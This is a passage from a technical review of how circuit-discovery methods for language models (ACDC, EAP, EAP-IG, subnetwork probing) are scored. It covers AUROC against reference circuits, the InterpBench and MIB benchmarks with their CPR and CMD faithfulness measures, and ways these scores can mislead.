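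A low false-positive rate can also make a discovered circuit look more accurate than it is, because the reference circuit is usually a tiny part of the model. In Conmy and colleagues' graph of GPT-2 small, the IOI reference has 1,041 of the 32,923 edges, which leaves 31,882 outside it. A false-positive rate of 1 percent looks excellent on the plot but adds about 319 wrong edges. A rate of 10 percent adds about 3,188, so even a circuit that contained the entire reference would have a precision of only about 25 percent.

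Suppose a method ranks 1,594 wrong edges first and then all 1,041 right ones. Its true-positive rate stays at 0 until the false-positive rate reaches 5 percent, then jumps to 1, so its AUROC is 0.95. Yet any circuit of a reasonable size built from its top-ranked edges would contain only wrong edges.

The AUROC gives equal weight to every false-positive rate, including rates at which the circuit is far too large to study. Most points on the best curves in the 2023 comparison came from runs that kept more than a tenth of the model's edges, and Conmy and colleagues did not expect such runs to matter much for circuit discovery. Precision and recall at the desired circuit size are therefore worth checking alongside the AUROC.

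### The 2023 comparison

Conmy and colleagues compared ACDC with subnetwork probing (SP) and HISP, which keep every edge between the nodes they select, on the three language tasks and two compiled transformers. The searches used KL divergence on the language tasks and the distance from the correct output list on the compiled models. These are the edge AUROCs:

| Task | ACDC, resampling | HISP, resampling | SP, resampling | ACDC, zeros | HISP, zeros | SP, zeros |
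|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 0.869 | 0.789 | 0.823 | 0.539 | 0.792 | 0.486 |
| Greater-than | 0.853 | 0.693 | 0.806 | 0.701 | 0.693 | 0.163 |
| Docstring | 0.982 | 0.805 | 0.937 | 0.906 | 0.805 | 0.428 |
| Share of x's (compiled) | 0.679 | 0.679 | 0.525 | 1.000 | 0.679 | 0.829 |
| List reversal (compiled) | 0.200 | 0.577 | 0.193 | 1.000 | 0.577 | 0.801 |

With resampling, ACDC leads on all three language tasks. With zeros, it drops to 0.539 on IOI and HISP wins easily. On the compiled models the change goes the other way, and ACDC rises from 0.679 and 0.200 to a perfect score on both. (HISP's scores are the same to three decimals on four of the five tasks, which is odd, since its formula uses different activations for the two ablations.)

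The metric matters about as much. Switching from KL divergence to logit difference on IOI, still with resampling, lowered ACDC's AUROC from 0.869 to 0.589 and raised HISP's to 0.836, reversing the order of the three methods. Scoring nodes instead of edges can also change the ranking. ACDC and HISP tie at 0.679 on the edges of the x-counting model, but on its nodes HISP scores 0.909 and ACDC 0.750.

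In Conmy and colleagues' table, HISP scores 0.577 on list reversal and ACDC scores 0.200 in the setup they describe. Their main text nevertheless says that ACDC beats both rivals on this task, and gives that as one reason for ranking it best of the three overall. The ranking holds in a much narrower case, the language tasks with resampling and KL divergence. Even there, the IOI result is based on only 50 prompts, all from a single sentence template.

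### What a failed test shows

List reversal is the most useful case for interpreting a low score. Because the model is compiled, an error in a hand-found circuit can't explain the result. ACDC's search can also find the circuit, since it gets a perfect score with zero ablation. The 0.200 is therefore a score for ACDC combined with a particular ablation and set of corrupted prompts.

The corrupted prompt for each list was another list from the same dataset. A component that depends only on position has the same activation on both, so replacing that activation changes nothing and ACDC deletes the component. To fix this, Conmy and colleagues randomized the position information in the corrupted runs. Without this change, ACDC recovered none of these components. With it, the score was still 0.200, so positions can't be the whole explanation.

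A score this low doesn't have to mean that ACDC tends to select wrong edges over correct ones, either. The list-reversal circuit has 15 edges. A run that returned only three of them would miss most of the circuit but include no wrong edges. Its true-positive rate would be 0.2, and if no other run improved on it, the pessimistic curve would give an AUROC of exactly 0.200.

A researcher whose method fails a benchmark should therefore try another ablation and another metric before concluding that the search is at fault. A choice that works on a model with a known circuit may also be wrong for a language model. For example, zero ablation fixed ACDC's poor results on the compiled models but made it perform badly on IOI.

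### EAP against ACDC

Syed and colleagues used the same kind of comparison to test EAP against ACDC on IOI, greater-than and docstring completion. EAP had the highest AUROC on two of the tasks and on average, and ACDC with KL divergence had the highest on the third task.

On IOI, most of the edges that EAP scored highest were in the reference circuit. Only six edges outside it had an estimated effect larger than 0.25 in either direction. This is better evidence than the AUROC that EAP is useful in practice, because a researcher would look at the few highest-scoring edges first.

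The result is still puzzling, because EAP only approximates the patching that ACDC does directly, and its estimates on the docstring task were poor. Evidently, a method can agree with a reference circuit without estimating patching effects well. The comparison covers only three tasks, with one reference for each, so it can't show whether EAP is better at finding circuits or just happens to match these references.

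The three references soon became the standard test for other methods. In *Sparse Autoencoders Enable Scalable and Reliable Circuit Identification in Language Models*, O'Neill and Bui (2024) tested a method that does no patching. It trains a small network on ten prompts to compress each attention head's output into a code, then selects the heads with codes that appear only when the prompt has a right answer. Finding a circuit in GPT-2 small takes less than 15 seconds. They report higher AUROCs than ACDC, HISP and SP, except on docstring edges, where ACDC did better. Their method also found the negative name movers, which ACDC tends to miss.

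O'Neill and Bui averaged each competing method's AUROC over KL divergence and the task metric. This averaging would lower ACDC's AUROC from 0.869 to 0.729 on the 2023 figures for IOI with resampling. A researcher using ACDC would choose the better metric, so the average overstates the lead their method would have in practice.

### Five methods on InterpBench

InterpBench allows a larger comparison in which the correct circuit doesn't depend on earlier human analysis. Gupta and colleagues ran ACDC, EAP, EAP-IG, and both the node and edge versions of SP on the 16 main program-based models. Before scoring, they merged the queries, keys and values into whole attention heads, because training had fixed the role of each head but not of the parts inside it. A method therefore didn't lose points for choosing the wrong part of the right head.

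Comparisons between two methods used the Vargha–Delaney effect size, which is the chance that a randomly chosen AUROC from one method's 16 scores is higher than one randomly chosen from the other's, with ties counting half. A value of 0.5 means no difference, and values above 0.71 conventionally count as large.

| ACDC compared with | Effect size | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| EAP | 0.910 | 0.00006 |
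| SP on nodes | 0.742 | 0.0004 |
| EAP-IG | 0.555 | 0.10 |
| SP on edges | 0.541 | 0.03 |

ACDC, EAP-IG and edge SP score highest and are close together, node SP is clearly worse, and EAP is last. The larger number of models helped reveal the gap between ACDC and node SP, which had been hard to see on the five tasks of 2023. The ranking does not hold for all 16 models. For example, on a program that checks whether each word has an odd or even number of letters, every method except EAP beat ACDC, and nobody has explained why.

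Edge SP has a smaller effect size than EAP-IG but a lower p-value. Gupta and colleagues name a test for two independent groups, but with 16 scores per method, such a test would give a p-value of about 0.7 for an effect size of 0.541. The reported values fit a paired test much better, which would compare the two methods on each model. If the test was paired, ACDC's advantage over edge SP is fairly consistent but small, and the effect size is the better guide to whether that advantage matters.

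EAP came first on two of the three language tasks but last on the InterpBench models. Gupta and colleagues suspect these models' very small gradients, but those alone wouldn't explain the result, because shrinking every edge's score by the same factor leaves the ranking unchanged. The gradients would have to be misleadingly small for some edges and not for others, as in the OR gate. This explanation fits the good performance of EAP-IG, which was designed to avoid that problem.

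### How a diagram becomes a list of edges

Computing an AUROC requires a label for every edge, but the researchers who found the reference circuits published diagrams with arrows between groups of heads. Conmy and colleagues converted each arrow into edges by connecting every head in one group to every head in the next. For instance, the arrow from the four S-inhibition heads to the three name movers in the IOI circuit becomes 12 edges, although some of them may contribute nothing.

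Each task also needed its own decisions:

- **IOI.** Conmy and colleagues write that they added all connections between the MLP layers and the published circuit's heads, which brought the total to 1,041 edges.
- **Greater-than.** The published circuit includes every earlier connection into the queries of the heads that read the start year. These connections would have made up more than half of the edges, so Conmy and colleagues kept only those from the early MLP layers. If the full set had doubled the reference from 262 to 524 edges, the recall of ACDC's 68 edges would have been 13 percent instead of 26.
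- **Docstring.** Conmy and colleagues reconstructed the connections from Heimersheim and Janiak's untested description and left out two heads that they considered irrelevant to these prompts. They give the size as 37 edges in most places and 39 in one.

Other researchers arrived at different edge lists. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, start from the same three published analyses but count 963 edges for IOI, 235 for greater-than and 24 for docstring. The full graph of GPT-2 small also varies, with 32,923 edges in Conmy and colleagues' version and 32,491 in Hanna and colleagues'. AUROCs from two papers are therefore not strictly comparable, even when both are for "the IOI circuit".

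The first MLP layer in GPT-2 small is a particularly awkward case. Gupta and colleagues found that patching it changed the model's answer on IOI 99.9 percent of the time, far more often than patching a typical head in the circuit. They write that the reference used to test ACDC doesn't label this layer as part of the circuit. This seems to conflict with Conmy and colleagues' statement that they included the connections to MLP layers. If the reference does exclude the layer, a method loses points for finding one of the most important components in the model.

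Even when a circuit is built into a model, the set of edges that counts as correct depends on a convention. InterpBench specifies which components belong to a circuit, and its own tests leave all of a retained component's outgoing edges in place. Geng and colleagues found that keeping only the edges listed in the circuit's graph could lose some of those components' contributions. They therefore kept every outgoing edge of each retained component, which reproduced the original outputs almost exactly but expanded one circuit from 30 edges to 587. A method that returned only the 30 listed edges would have perfect recall against the original list and about 5 percent recall against the expanded one.

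### How well the reference circuits perform

A reference circuit can also be wrong about the model. Conmy and colleagues ran each of their three edge lists as a circuit, with corrupted activations everywhere else:

| Task | Measure | Full model | Reference circuit | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | Logit difference | 4.11 | 3.24 | 0.44 |
| Greater-than | Probability difference | 84% | 72% | 0.078 |
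| Docstring | Logit difference | 0.48 | −1.6 | 1.1 |

The IOI reference keeps 79 percent of the model's logit difference, and the greater-than reference keeps 86 percent of its probability difference. (The full model's logit difference on IOI is 4.11 with one sentence template. Wang and colleagues reported an average of 3.56 over many templates.) The docstring reference doesn't do its task. Its logit difference is negative, so on average it gives a wrong argument name a higher logit than the correct one. Yet ACDC had its best AUROC, 0.982, on docstring.

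Geng and colleagues found a similar divide with their own edge lists and a different measure. Their IOI reference circuit gave the same answer as the full model on 99 percent of test prompts, and their greater-than reference chose a valid year 99.7 percent of the time. Their docstring reference matched the model on only 34 percent of prompts. Circuits of the same size, 24 edges, averaged 36 percent when found by ACDC and 37 percent when found by edge SP. These gains are small, but AUROC would penalize the discovered circuits wherever they differ from the reference.

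When a reference circuit contains only a small fraction of the model's edges, superfluous edges in the reference lower a perfect method's AUROC much more than the same number of missing edges. Suppose a tenth of the 1,041 IOI edges are superfluous, and a perfect method ranks these at random among the irrelevant edges. The other nine-tenths rank above every edge outside the reference, and the superfluous tenth rank above half of them on average, so the AUROC is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.95. If the reference instead omits 104 important edges, a perfect method ranks them near the top, but they are only 0.3 percent of the edges outside the reference, so the AUROC stays above 0.99.

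The AUROC is thus sensitive to superfluous edges in the reference but barely affected by missing ones. Connecting every head in one group to every head in the next is the kind of step that adds superfluous edges. ACDC's lead over SP on IOI, 0.869 to 0.823, is about the size of the penalty in this example. Superfluous edges could account for some of that lead, depending on how each method ranks them, but nobody can check this without knowing which edges are superfluous.

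### When overlap and faithfulness come apart

Hanna and colleagues challenged the use of overlap more directly. In GPT-2 small, the circuits from both EAP and EAP-IG shared most of their nodes with reference circuits found by patching. But on several tasks, the EAP-IG circuits reproduced the model's behavior better. Judged by overlap, the two methods looked about equally good, which hid a difference that matters to anyone who plans to study the circuit in place of the model. Hanna and colleagues concluded that measuring overlap is "no substitute for measuring faithfulness".

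Node overlap ignores wiring, so two circuits with the same heads but different connections get the same score. Edge overlap counts every edge equally, although a few may be indispensable, such as the edge into the first MLP layer that EAP undervalued on subject–verb agreement.

ACDC's results on the docstring task show the difference in numbers:

| Circuit | Edges | Logit difference | KL divergence |
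|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 1,377 | 0.48 | 0 |
| Reference | 37 | −1.6 | 1.1 |
| ACDC with KL divergence, high threshold | 34 | −1.7 | 1.2 |
| ACDC with logit difference | 98 | 0.32 | 0.67 |

The 34-edge circuit closely resembles the reference and performs just as badly as it does. The 98-edge circuit matches the model's behavior much more closely, but at least 61 of its edges must count as wrong, because the reference has only 37. Part of its advantage comes from its size, because a larger circuit leaves less of the model corrupted.

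Geng and colleagues controlled for circuit size in their experiments on InterpBench. For a program that scales a list by its largest element, they ran EAP-IG with 30 random seeds and made every circuit the same size as the known one, 127 edges. The 30 circuits were all different, so at most one could be the known circuit, but on average they matched the model's answers 100 percent of the time. Some of the differences are probably harmless, because the converted reference includes connections from the circuit's components to parts of the model that have no effect on the answer. Those connections would still count as part of the circuit in an AUROC calculation, whereas comparing answers with the model's could not distinguish the 30 circuits.

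## Scoring a circuit by how well it reproduces the model

Most behaviors have no published circuit to compare a discovered one with, edge by edge. Faithfulness can still be measured, because it compares the circuit with the model itself. But researchers have often defined faithfulness with different formulas, prompts and circuit sizes, which makes results from different papers hard to compare. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues built the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (*MIB*) to standardize these choices, and presented the final version at ICML in July 2025.

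### The faithfulness ratio

MIB uses the logit difference m, which is the logit of the clean prompt's answer minus the logit of the corrupted prompt's answer. The faithfulness of a circuit C is

f(C) = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅)),

where N is the full model and ∅ is the empty circuit, in which every component is ablated. MIB ablates by resampling from the corrupted prompt, so the empty circuit behaves like the full model on that prompt. The formula is therefore the same rescaled logit difference that researchers use for single patches, applied to a whole circuit.

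Suppose the full model has a logit difference of 3 on an IOI prompt, and the empty circuit has −3 because the corrupted prompt makes the other name more likely. In MIB, a circuit with a logit difference of 1.5 then has a faithfulness of (1.5 + 3)/(3 + 3) = 0.75. Wang and colleagues' figure of 87 percent for their IOI circuit was a plain ratio of the circuit's score to the model's, which would give the circuit in this example only 1.5/3 = 0.5. A circuit that gives both names equal logits would score 0 by the plain ratio but 0.5 in MIB, so faithfulness figures from different papers may not be comparable.

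A circuit with a logit difference of 6 scores 1.5, and there is no upper limit. Whether 1.5 is better than 1 depends on the researcher's goal. It is a success for researchers looking for the components that help a model do a task. Others look for everything that affects the task, including components that lower the right answer's logit, such as the negative name movers. For them, 1.5 is as large an error as 0.5. Mueller and colleagues consider both goals legitimate and define a separate score for each.

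### CPR and CMD

Both scores cover many circuit sizes, so that a method's rank doesn't depend on where someone set a threshold. Let Cₖ be the circuit that a method returns when it may keep a share k of the model's edges. The two scores are

CPR = ∫₀¹ f(Cₖ) dk

CMD = ∫₀¹ |1 − f(Cₖ)| dk.

The integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the faithfulness curve, and higher is better. It measures how well a method finds the components that make the model good at the task. The integrated circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and the line at 1, and 0 is best. It measures how closely the method's circuits match the model's behavior.

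This example uses two made-up methods, each tested at four circuit sizes. Faithfulness is always 0 for the empty circuit and 1 for the full model.

| Share of edges kept | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1 | CPR | CMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness, method A | 0 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 1.4 | 1.0 | 1.05 | 0.27 |
| Faithfulness, method B | 0 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.93 | 0.07 |

The area comes from the trapezoidal rule, which multiplies the width of each interval by the average height at its two ends. For method A:

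CPR = 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 1.2 + 0.5 × 1.2 = 1.05

Its distances from 1 are 1, 0.6, 0, 0.4 and 0, which give:

CMD = 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.27

Method A does better on CPR because its circuit with half the edges outperforms the full model, perhaps by leaving out components that push the model away from the right answer. Method B does better on CMD because its circuits match the model closely at all but the smallest sizes. Method B's CPR and CMD add up to 1, as they must for any curve that never rises above 1.

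In MIB's results, CPR and CMD usually come from different circuits. For CPR, Mueller and colleagues keep the edges with the highest scores, so edges that hurt performance come last. For CMD, they keep the edges with the largest absolute scores. Exact edge patching can therefore have a CPR of 2.30 and a CMD of 0.02 on the same task. On a single curve, a CPR of 2.30 would mean a CMD of at least 1.30.

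### Large circuits dominate both areas

MIB measures faithfulness at ten sizes: 0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100 percent of the edges. The sizes are closely spaced at the small end, but the area weights each interval by its width. The interval from 50 to 100 percent makes up half of the total width, and the range below 10 percent makes up a tenth. The IOI reference circuit has about 3 percent of GPT-2 small's edges, so circuits of that size or smaller account for about 3 percent of the width.

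This explains why random circuits, which Mueller and colleagues include as a baseline, have a CPR of 0.25 and a CMD of 0.75 on IOI in GPT-2 small. A method gets these scores if its circuits recover nothing at any size up to half of the model. The curve then rises in a straight line from 0 to 1 over the last interval, and the area under that line is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.

Small differences in CMD among the best methods can correspond to large differences in circuit size. Suppose one method's circuits recover nothing up to 1 percent of the edges and match the model from 2 percent onwards. Its CMD is 0.015. If another method's circuits recover nothing up to 2 percent and match the model from 5 percent onwards, its CMD is 0.035. The scores differ by only 0.02, but in GPT-2 small the first method needs about 650 edges and the second about 1,600, which matters a lot to someone who has to study them.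 For anyone who wants a small circuit, faithfulness at that size therefore matters as well as the area.

Another convention allows circuits built from different units to be compared by how many edges they keep. A whole node counts as all of its outgoing edges. If a circuit keeps only some dimensions of a node's output, it counts as keeping that fraction of each outgoing edge. For example, keeping 192 of the 768 dimensions of a head's output in GPT-2 small counts as keeping a quarter of every edge that leaves the head.

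### Tasks, prompts and models

MIB's circuit track has four tasks. Mueller and colleagues chose IOI and arithmetic because researchers had already studied them extensively. They added multiple-choice questions and the AI2 Reasoning Challenge (ARC), which researchers had not studied extensively, because they thought that working on the same few tasks can produce methods that improve only on those tasks.

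- **IOI** uses 43 sentence templates, with 166 first names, 247 places and 319 objects. Some come from the original study. ChatGPT generated others, which the researchers checked by hand.
- **Arithmetic** asks for the sum or difference of two numbers of up to two digits, in six phrasings such as "The sum of 27 and 64 is:".
- **Multiple choice** asks for the color of an object when the prompt has just stated it, with four lettered options. The model needs no outside knowledge, so the task isolates the ability to pick the right letter.
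- **ARC** consists of grade-school science questions with four options, such as how a tiger gets its stripes. MIB scores the easy and the challenge questions separately.

Each prompt has fixed corrupted versions, which MIB calls counterfactual inputs. For IOI, the circuit track changes the second mention of the repeated name to the other name, as in Nanda's example with the bag. For arithmetic, it replaces both numbers with random ones. For the multiple-choice and ARC questions, the corrupted prompts can move the right answer to another position or change the answer letters.

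The models are GPT-2 small, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B, which has nearly 70 times as many parameters as GPT-2 small. Mueller and colleagues tested each model only on tasks it can do. They tested GPT-2 small on IOI alone, since it gets 6 percent of the multiple-choice questions right. They didn't test Qwen and Gemma on arithmetic because those models split numbers into single digits. This leaves 11 task-model pairs, counting the two ARC sets separately.

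On IOI, Llama outputs the right name only 71 percent of the time when any token may come next, but it always ranks the right name above the other name. The logit difference compares only these two names, so a circuit can score well without explaining why Llama sometimes outputs a different token.

Researchers can develop a method on public prompts, but the leaderboard uses a private test set. They upload either an importance score for every edge or nine circuits, each with a fixed maximum size, and the benchmark's maintainers run the evaluation. The private IOI prompts use names, objects and templates that don't appear in the public ones, which makes it harder to do well by tuning a method to particular sentences.

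The leaderboard has one column for a plain average of the scores and another for an average taken after passing each score through a sigmoid, which maps any number to between 0 and 1. The sigmoid keeps a single very high CPR from dominating the average, but it also compresses the differences in CMD a lot. A perfect score of 0 becomes 0.5, and a random circuit's 0.75 becomes 0.68.

### Which methods scored best

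Mueller and colleagues conclude that EAP-IG, which averages gradients over blends of the clean and corrupted prompts, is the best method on average by both scores. They also tested a variant, EAP-IG-activations, that blends the activations at each layer instead of the input embeddings, which multiplies the computation by the number of layers. Information flow routes (IFR) uses no patching and keeps an edge when the sender's output closely resembles the receiver's input.

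These are the results for IOI. The last column is the edge AUROC on a small extra model that Mueller and colleagues trained to contain a known IOI circuit:

| Method | Ablation used in the search | CMD, GPT-2 small | CMD, Qwen | CPR, GPT-2 small | AUROC, known circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact edge patching | corrupted prompt | 0.02 | 0.49 | 2.30 | 0.28 |
| EAP | corrupted prompt | 0.03 | 0.15 | 1.20 | 0.73 |
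| EAP | mean | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.29 | 0.78 |
| EAP | learned constants | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.95 | 0.77 |
| EAP-IG | corrupted prompt | 0.03 | 0.02 | 1.85 | 0.71 |
| EAP-IG-activations | corrupted prompt | 0.03 | 0.01 | 1.82 | 0.81 |
| UGS | corrupted prompt | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.97 | 0.74 |
| IFR | none | 0.42 | 0.69 | 0.58 | 0.71 |
| Random | none | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.25 | 0.44 |

EAP-IG clearly leads on CPR, with an average of 1.56 over all 11 pairs, compared with 1.30 for EAP-IG-activations and 0.93 for plain EAP. On CMD, where lower is better, its lead is small, with 0.068 for EAP-IG, 0.075 for EAP and 0.095 for EAP-IG-activations. That lead depends on one result, IOI in Qwen, where EAP does much worse. Over the other ten pairs, EAP has a slightly lower average CMD than EAP-IG. A researcher who cares about matching the model and has little computing time would lose little by starting with EAP.

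UGS, the learned-mask method, comes close to EAP-IG on CMD in the cases Mueller and colleagues could run, but it needs too much memory for the larger models. Its lower CPR is unsurprising, because its training objective rewards matching the model rather than outperforming it.

Circuits built from parts of nodes usually do badly, because each part brings in a share of all the node's outgoing edges. For instance, the node version of EAP-IG has a CMD of 0.27 on IOI in GPT-2 small. Mueller and colleagues write that node-level circuits do poorly on all metrics, but their CPR results include clear exceptions. On multiple choice in Llama, the node version of EAP-IG has the highest CPR of any method, 1.87, compared with 1.05 for the edge version.

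A faithfulness test can favor methods that use the same ablation as the test. On IOI in GPT-2 small, EAP does about ten times better on CMD when it searches with corrupted activations than when it uses averages or learned constants. Mueller and colleagues expected this, partly because the evaluation also uses corrupted activations. On the model with a known circuit, however, averages and learned constants do slightly better. Some of the advantage on CMD may therefore come from searching with the same ablation as the test.

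### Exact patching does best in one model and worst in another

Exact edge patching measures each edge's effect by actually patching it, while EAP and EAP-IG only estimate the effect. It has the best CMD of any method on IOI in GPT-2 small, at 0.02. But on the model with a known IOI circuit, it has the lowest AUROC in the comparison, at 0.28, well below the 0.44 of random scores. These two figures and all the other AUROCs are the same in the April 2025 preprint of *MIB*, but many other values changed between the versions. For example, exact patching's CMD on multiple choice in Qwen went from 0.56 to 0.36. Multiple choice has only 50 public test questions, so small differences on it deserve little weight.

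Mueller and colleagues offer two explanations for the poor results of exact patching. It is so slow that they ran it on fewer examples than the other methods. It also tests each edge separately, which may not predict what happens when many edges are missing at once, as with the two parents of an OR gate. They add that UGS considers many edges together and still isn't the best method.

Neither explanation fully accounts for exact patching's low AUROC, and the cause is still unclear. Using few examples adds noise, but noise would normally pull the score towards 0.5, not far below it. EAP also scores edges separately, yet it reaches 0.73. Reversing exact patching's ranking would give 0.72, so the ranking seems to contain information about the circuit, but in the wrong direction.

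The two results also come from very different models. GPT-2 small has 12 layers with 12 heads each and a residual stream of 768 dimensions, and it learned IOI as a by-product of predicting text. The known-circuit model has 6 layers with 4 heads each and a residual stream of 64 dimensions. Mueller and colleagues trained it on IOI for 70 hours with InterpBench's method, so that it would implement a simplified version of the circuit. Both scores could be right if exact patching works well in the first model and badly in the second. But exact patching also did poorly on IOI in Qwen, an ordinary language model, with a CMD of 0.49, so the artificial training can't be the whole explanation.

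The benchmark reports AUROC for the known-circuit model and CPR and CMD for the four language models, so no model has both kinds of score. IFR ties with EAP-IG on AUROC, but its CMD on IOI in Llama is 0.83, worse than random. This disagreement might come from the scores or from the models, and only scoring the same circuits both ways would show which.

Mueller and colleagues included the known-circuit model partly because CPR and CMD don't measure completeness, which is hard to test without knowing which components matter. Some researchers test for it by removing the circuit and checking that the rest of the model fails. But removing only part of the full circuit can also break the behavior, so this test doesn't show that the circuit is complete.

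### The 2025 shared task

The BlackboxNLP workshop, a yearly meeting on analyzing language models, used MIB for an open competition in 2025. According to *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, three teams entered eight methods in the circuit track. All eight built on existing ideas and improved different parts of the circuit discovery process.

In *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, Mondorf, Wang and colleagues (2025) combined several discovery methods. Their parallel version averages each edge's scores from EAP, EAP-IG and EAP-IG-activations. Their sequential version uses the EAP-IG scores as the starting point for edge pruning, a slower method. A hybrid that averages all four sets of scores gave their best results overall.

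Nikankin and colleagues kept the EAP-IG scores but changed how they used them to pick edges. An edge can have a positive score on one sample of prompts and a negative score on another, so they recomputed the scores on many resamples of the training data and dropped the edges whose sign was unstable. They filled a fixed share of the circuit with the edges with the most positive scores and the rest with the edges with the largest absolute scores. Finally, they chose the circuit by integer linear programming, which optimizes the whole selection at once, instead of adding edges greedily.

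Brunello and colleagues scored complete paths from input to output, which lets them remove the effect of one path without disturbing others that share some of its edges.

The table compares the best entry on several pairs with the best baseline in the organizers' results:

| Score, task and model | Best baseline | Best entry | Entered by |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPR, IOI, GPT-2 small | 2.30 | 2.43 | Mondorf and colleagues |
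| CPR, IOI, Qwen | 1.63 | 1.88 | Mondorf and colleagues |
| CPR, IOI, Llama | 2.08 | 2.39 | Nikankin and colleagues |
| CPR, IOI, Gemma | 3.20 | 3.01 | Nikankin and colleagues |
| CPR, arithmetic, Llama | 0.99 | 1.04 | Nikankin and colleagues |
| CMD, multiple choice, Qwen | 0.05 | 0.04 | Mondorf and colleagues |
| CMD, multiple choice, Llama | 0.09 | 0.45 | Nikankin and colleagues |
| CMD, ARC easy, Gemma | 0.04 | 0.03 | Nikankin and colleagues |

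CPR improved unevenly, and most of the gains on CMD were only 0.01 because the baselines were already close to 0. The entry from Nikankin and colleagues failed badly on multiple choice in Llama. Brunello and colleagues had a similar problem on IOI, with a CMD of 0.02 in GPT-2 small but 0.57 in Qwen.

Some of the margins are probably smaller than they look. The organizers say all the results come from the private test set, but their baseline figures match those MIB reports for the public set. For the private set, MIB reports that exact patching has a CPR of 2.39 on IOI in GPT-2 small, which reduces the lead of Mondorf and colleagues from 0.13 to 0.04. It also reports a CMD of 0.01 for exact patching on that task, better than the 0.02 of the best entries.

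Mondorf and colleagues submitted results for only three of the 11 pairs, as did Brunello and colleagues. Nikankin and colleagues covered nine, and two of them, Dana Arad and Yonatan Belinkov, were also among the organizers. The organizers concluded that there was no clear winner and that the best method depends on the score. They also called for a comparison of running times, which the competition did not measure. They reported no AUROC for any entry, so we can't tell from the competition whether the new methods are better at recovering a known circuit. As of November 2025, the leaderboard was still open to new submissions.

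### Locating a variable inside a component

MIB's other track tests how well a method can find where a model stores a particular quantity. The researcher proposes a simple algorithm, such as adding two numbers and carrying the 1, and the method looks for the directions in the model's activations that encode one of the algorithm's variables. The evaluator then replaces the activations' values along those directions with the values from another prompt. If the model is solving 17 + 25 and the carried 1 becomes the 0 from 30 + 47, the answer should change from 42 to 32. Distributed alignment search, which learns the directions using the proposed algorithm as a guide, did best overall. Features from sparse autoencoders, networks that re-express activations as a larger set of rarely active features, were generally no better than the model's original dimensions. One team entered the shared task's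 version of this track, with two non-linear extensions of distributed alignment search. On questions about which continent a city is in, these raised the average score for Llama from 75 percent to 83 and 84 percent. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* cautions that non-linear methods can be flexible enough to learn a variable that the model doesn't use.

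## When the scores mislead

MIB's scores are comparable because everyone uses the same ablation, prompts and formula, but a high score doesn't mean the circuit is correct. The score may depend on the ablation or look good only beside a weak baseline, and the worse of two circuits may get the higher score. Even a circuit with a perfect score may be one of many that fit the behavior equally well.

### One circuit, many scores

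Wang and colleagues reported that their circuit for indirect object identification (IOI) keeps 87 percent of GPT-2 small's logit difference. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, rescored the same circuit with other reasonable ablations. The scores ranged from below 0 percent, where the circuit gives the wrong name the higher logit, to well above 100 percent.

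An experimenter who ablates everything outside a circuit has to decide how finely to divide the model, whether to replace nodes or edges, what to replace them with, and at which token positions. The experimenter could instead restore the circuit in a corrupted run or ablate the circuit itself. Miller and colleagues compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had made all the same choices.

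For the IOI circuit, they changed these choices:

- **Nodes or edges.** Wang and colleagues described a circuit made of edges but tested it by replacing whole heads. Replacing edges gave much higher scores.
- **Averages or single prompts.** Replacing activations with values from single prompts with three unrelated names gave lower scores than averaging over such prompts. The difference was statistically significant for nodes but not for edges.
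- **Token positions.** The circuit specifies where each head acts. Ablating at every position, including those where the circuit's heads do their work, lowered the scores.
- **Size of the average.** Wang and colleagues averaged over about seven prompts per sentence template. The score rose steadily as the average included more prompts.

The version of the test that best matches the original claim replaces edges and takes token positions into account. The circuit's median score on this version was well over 100 percent, so it typically does the task better than the model it is supposed to explain. Miller and colleagues argue that this result would have made the original researchers less confident in the circuit and might have led them to include different edges.

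Even the order of the arithmetic matters. In this made-up example, the circuit falls short on one prompt and overshoots on another:

| | Logit difference, full model | Logit difference, circuit | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1 | 4.0 | 3.0 | 75% |
| Prompt 2 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 200% |
| Average | 2.25 | 2.0 | 137.5% |

Dividing the average logit differences gives 2.0/2.25, or 89 percent, while averaging the two percentages gives 137.5 percent. Wang and colleagues used the first method, and Miller and colleagues found that the second gave substantially higher scores for the same circuit.

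The example also shows how an average can hide errors in opposite directions. On the real IOI prompts, the middle half of the scores spanned as much as 50 percentage points, and a few outliers reached tens of thousands of percent. The outliers are less of a concern than the wide middle range, because they come from prompts on which the full model barely favors either name, which makes the score's denominator close to zero. The circuit also scored consistently higher when the repeated name came first in the sentence ("When John and Mary ..., John gave") than when it came second, which the published explanation does not account for.

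Other circuits were just as sensitive. When Miller and colleagues replaced edges outside the docstring circuit, averages gave a much higher score than values from other prompts. A third circuit, in the language model Pythia-2.8B, recalls whether an athlete plays football, baseball or basketball. Replacing everything outside it with activations from a prompt about an athlete in a different sport gave an accuracy of 0 percent. Random guessing would give 33 percent, which is roughly what the model scored when averages replaced all its activations. The corrupted prompt had supplied a wrong answer as well as removing the right one. (The researchers who found this circuit wanted to locate where the model recalls the fact, not to find everything the task needs, so the low score doesn't refute them.)

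### When the answer key depends on the ablation

Scores can mislead even when the circuit is known. In the compiled transformer that computes the share of x's so far, the second-layer attention head uses its edge from the input only to get token positions. Positions are the same in every prompt, so resampling the edge's value changes nothing, but replacing it with zeros breaks the model.

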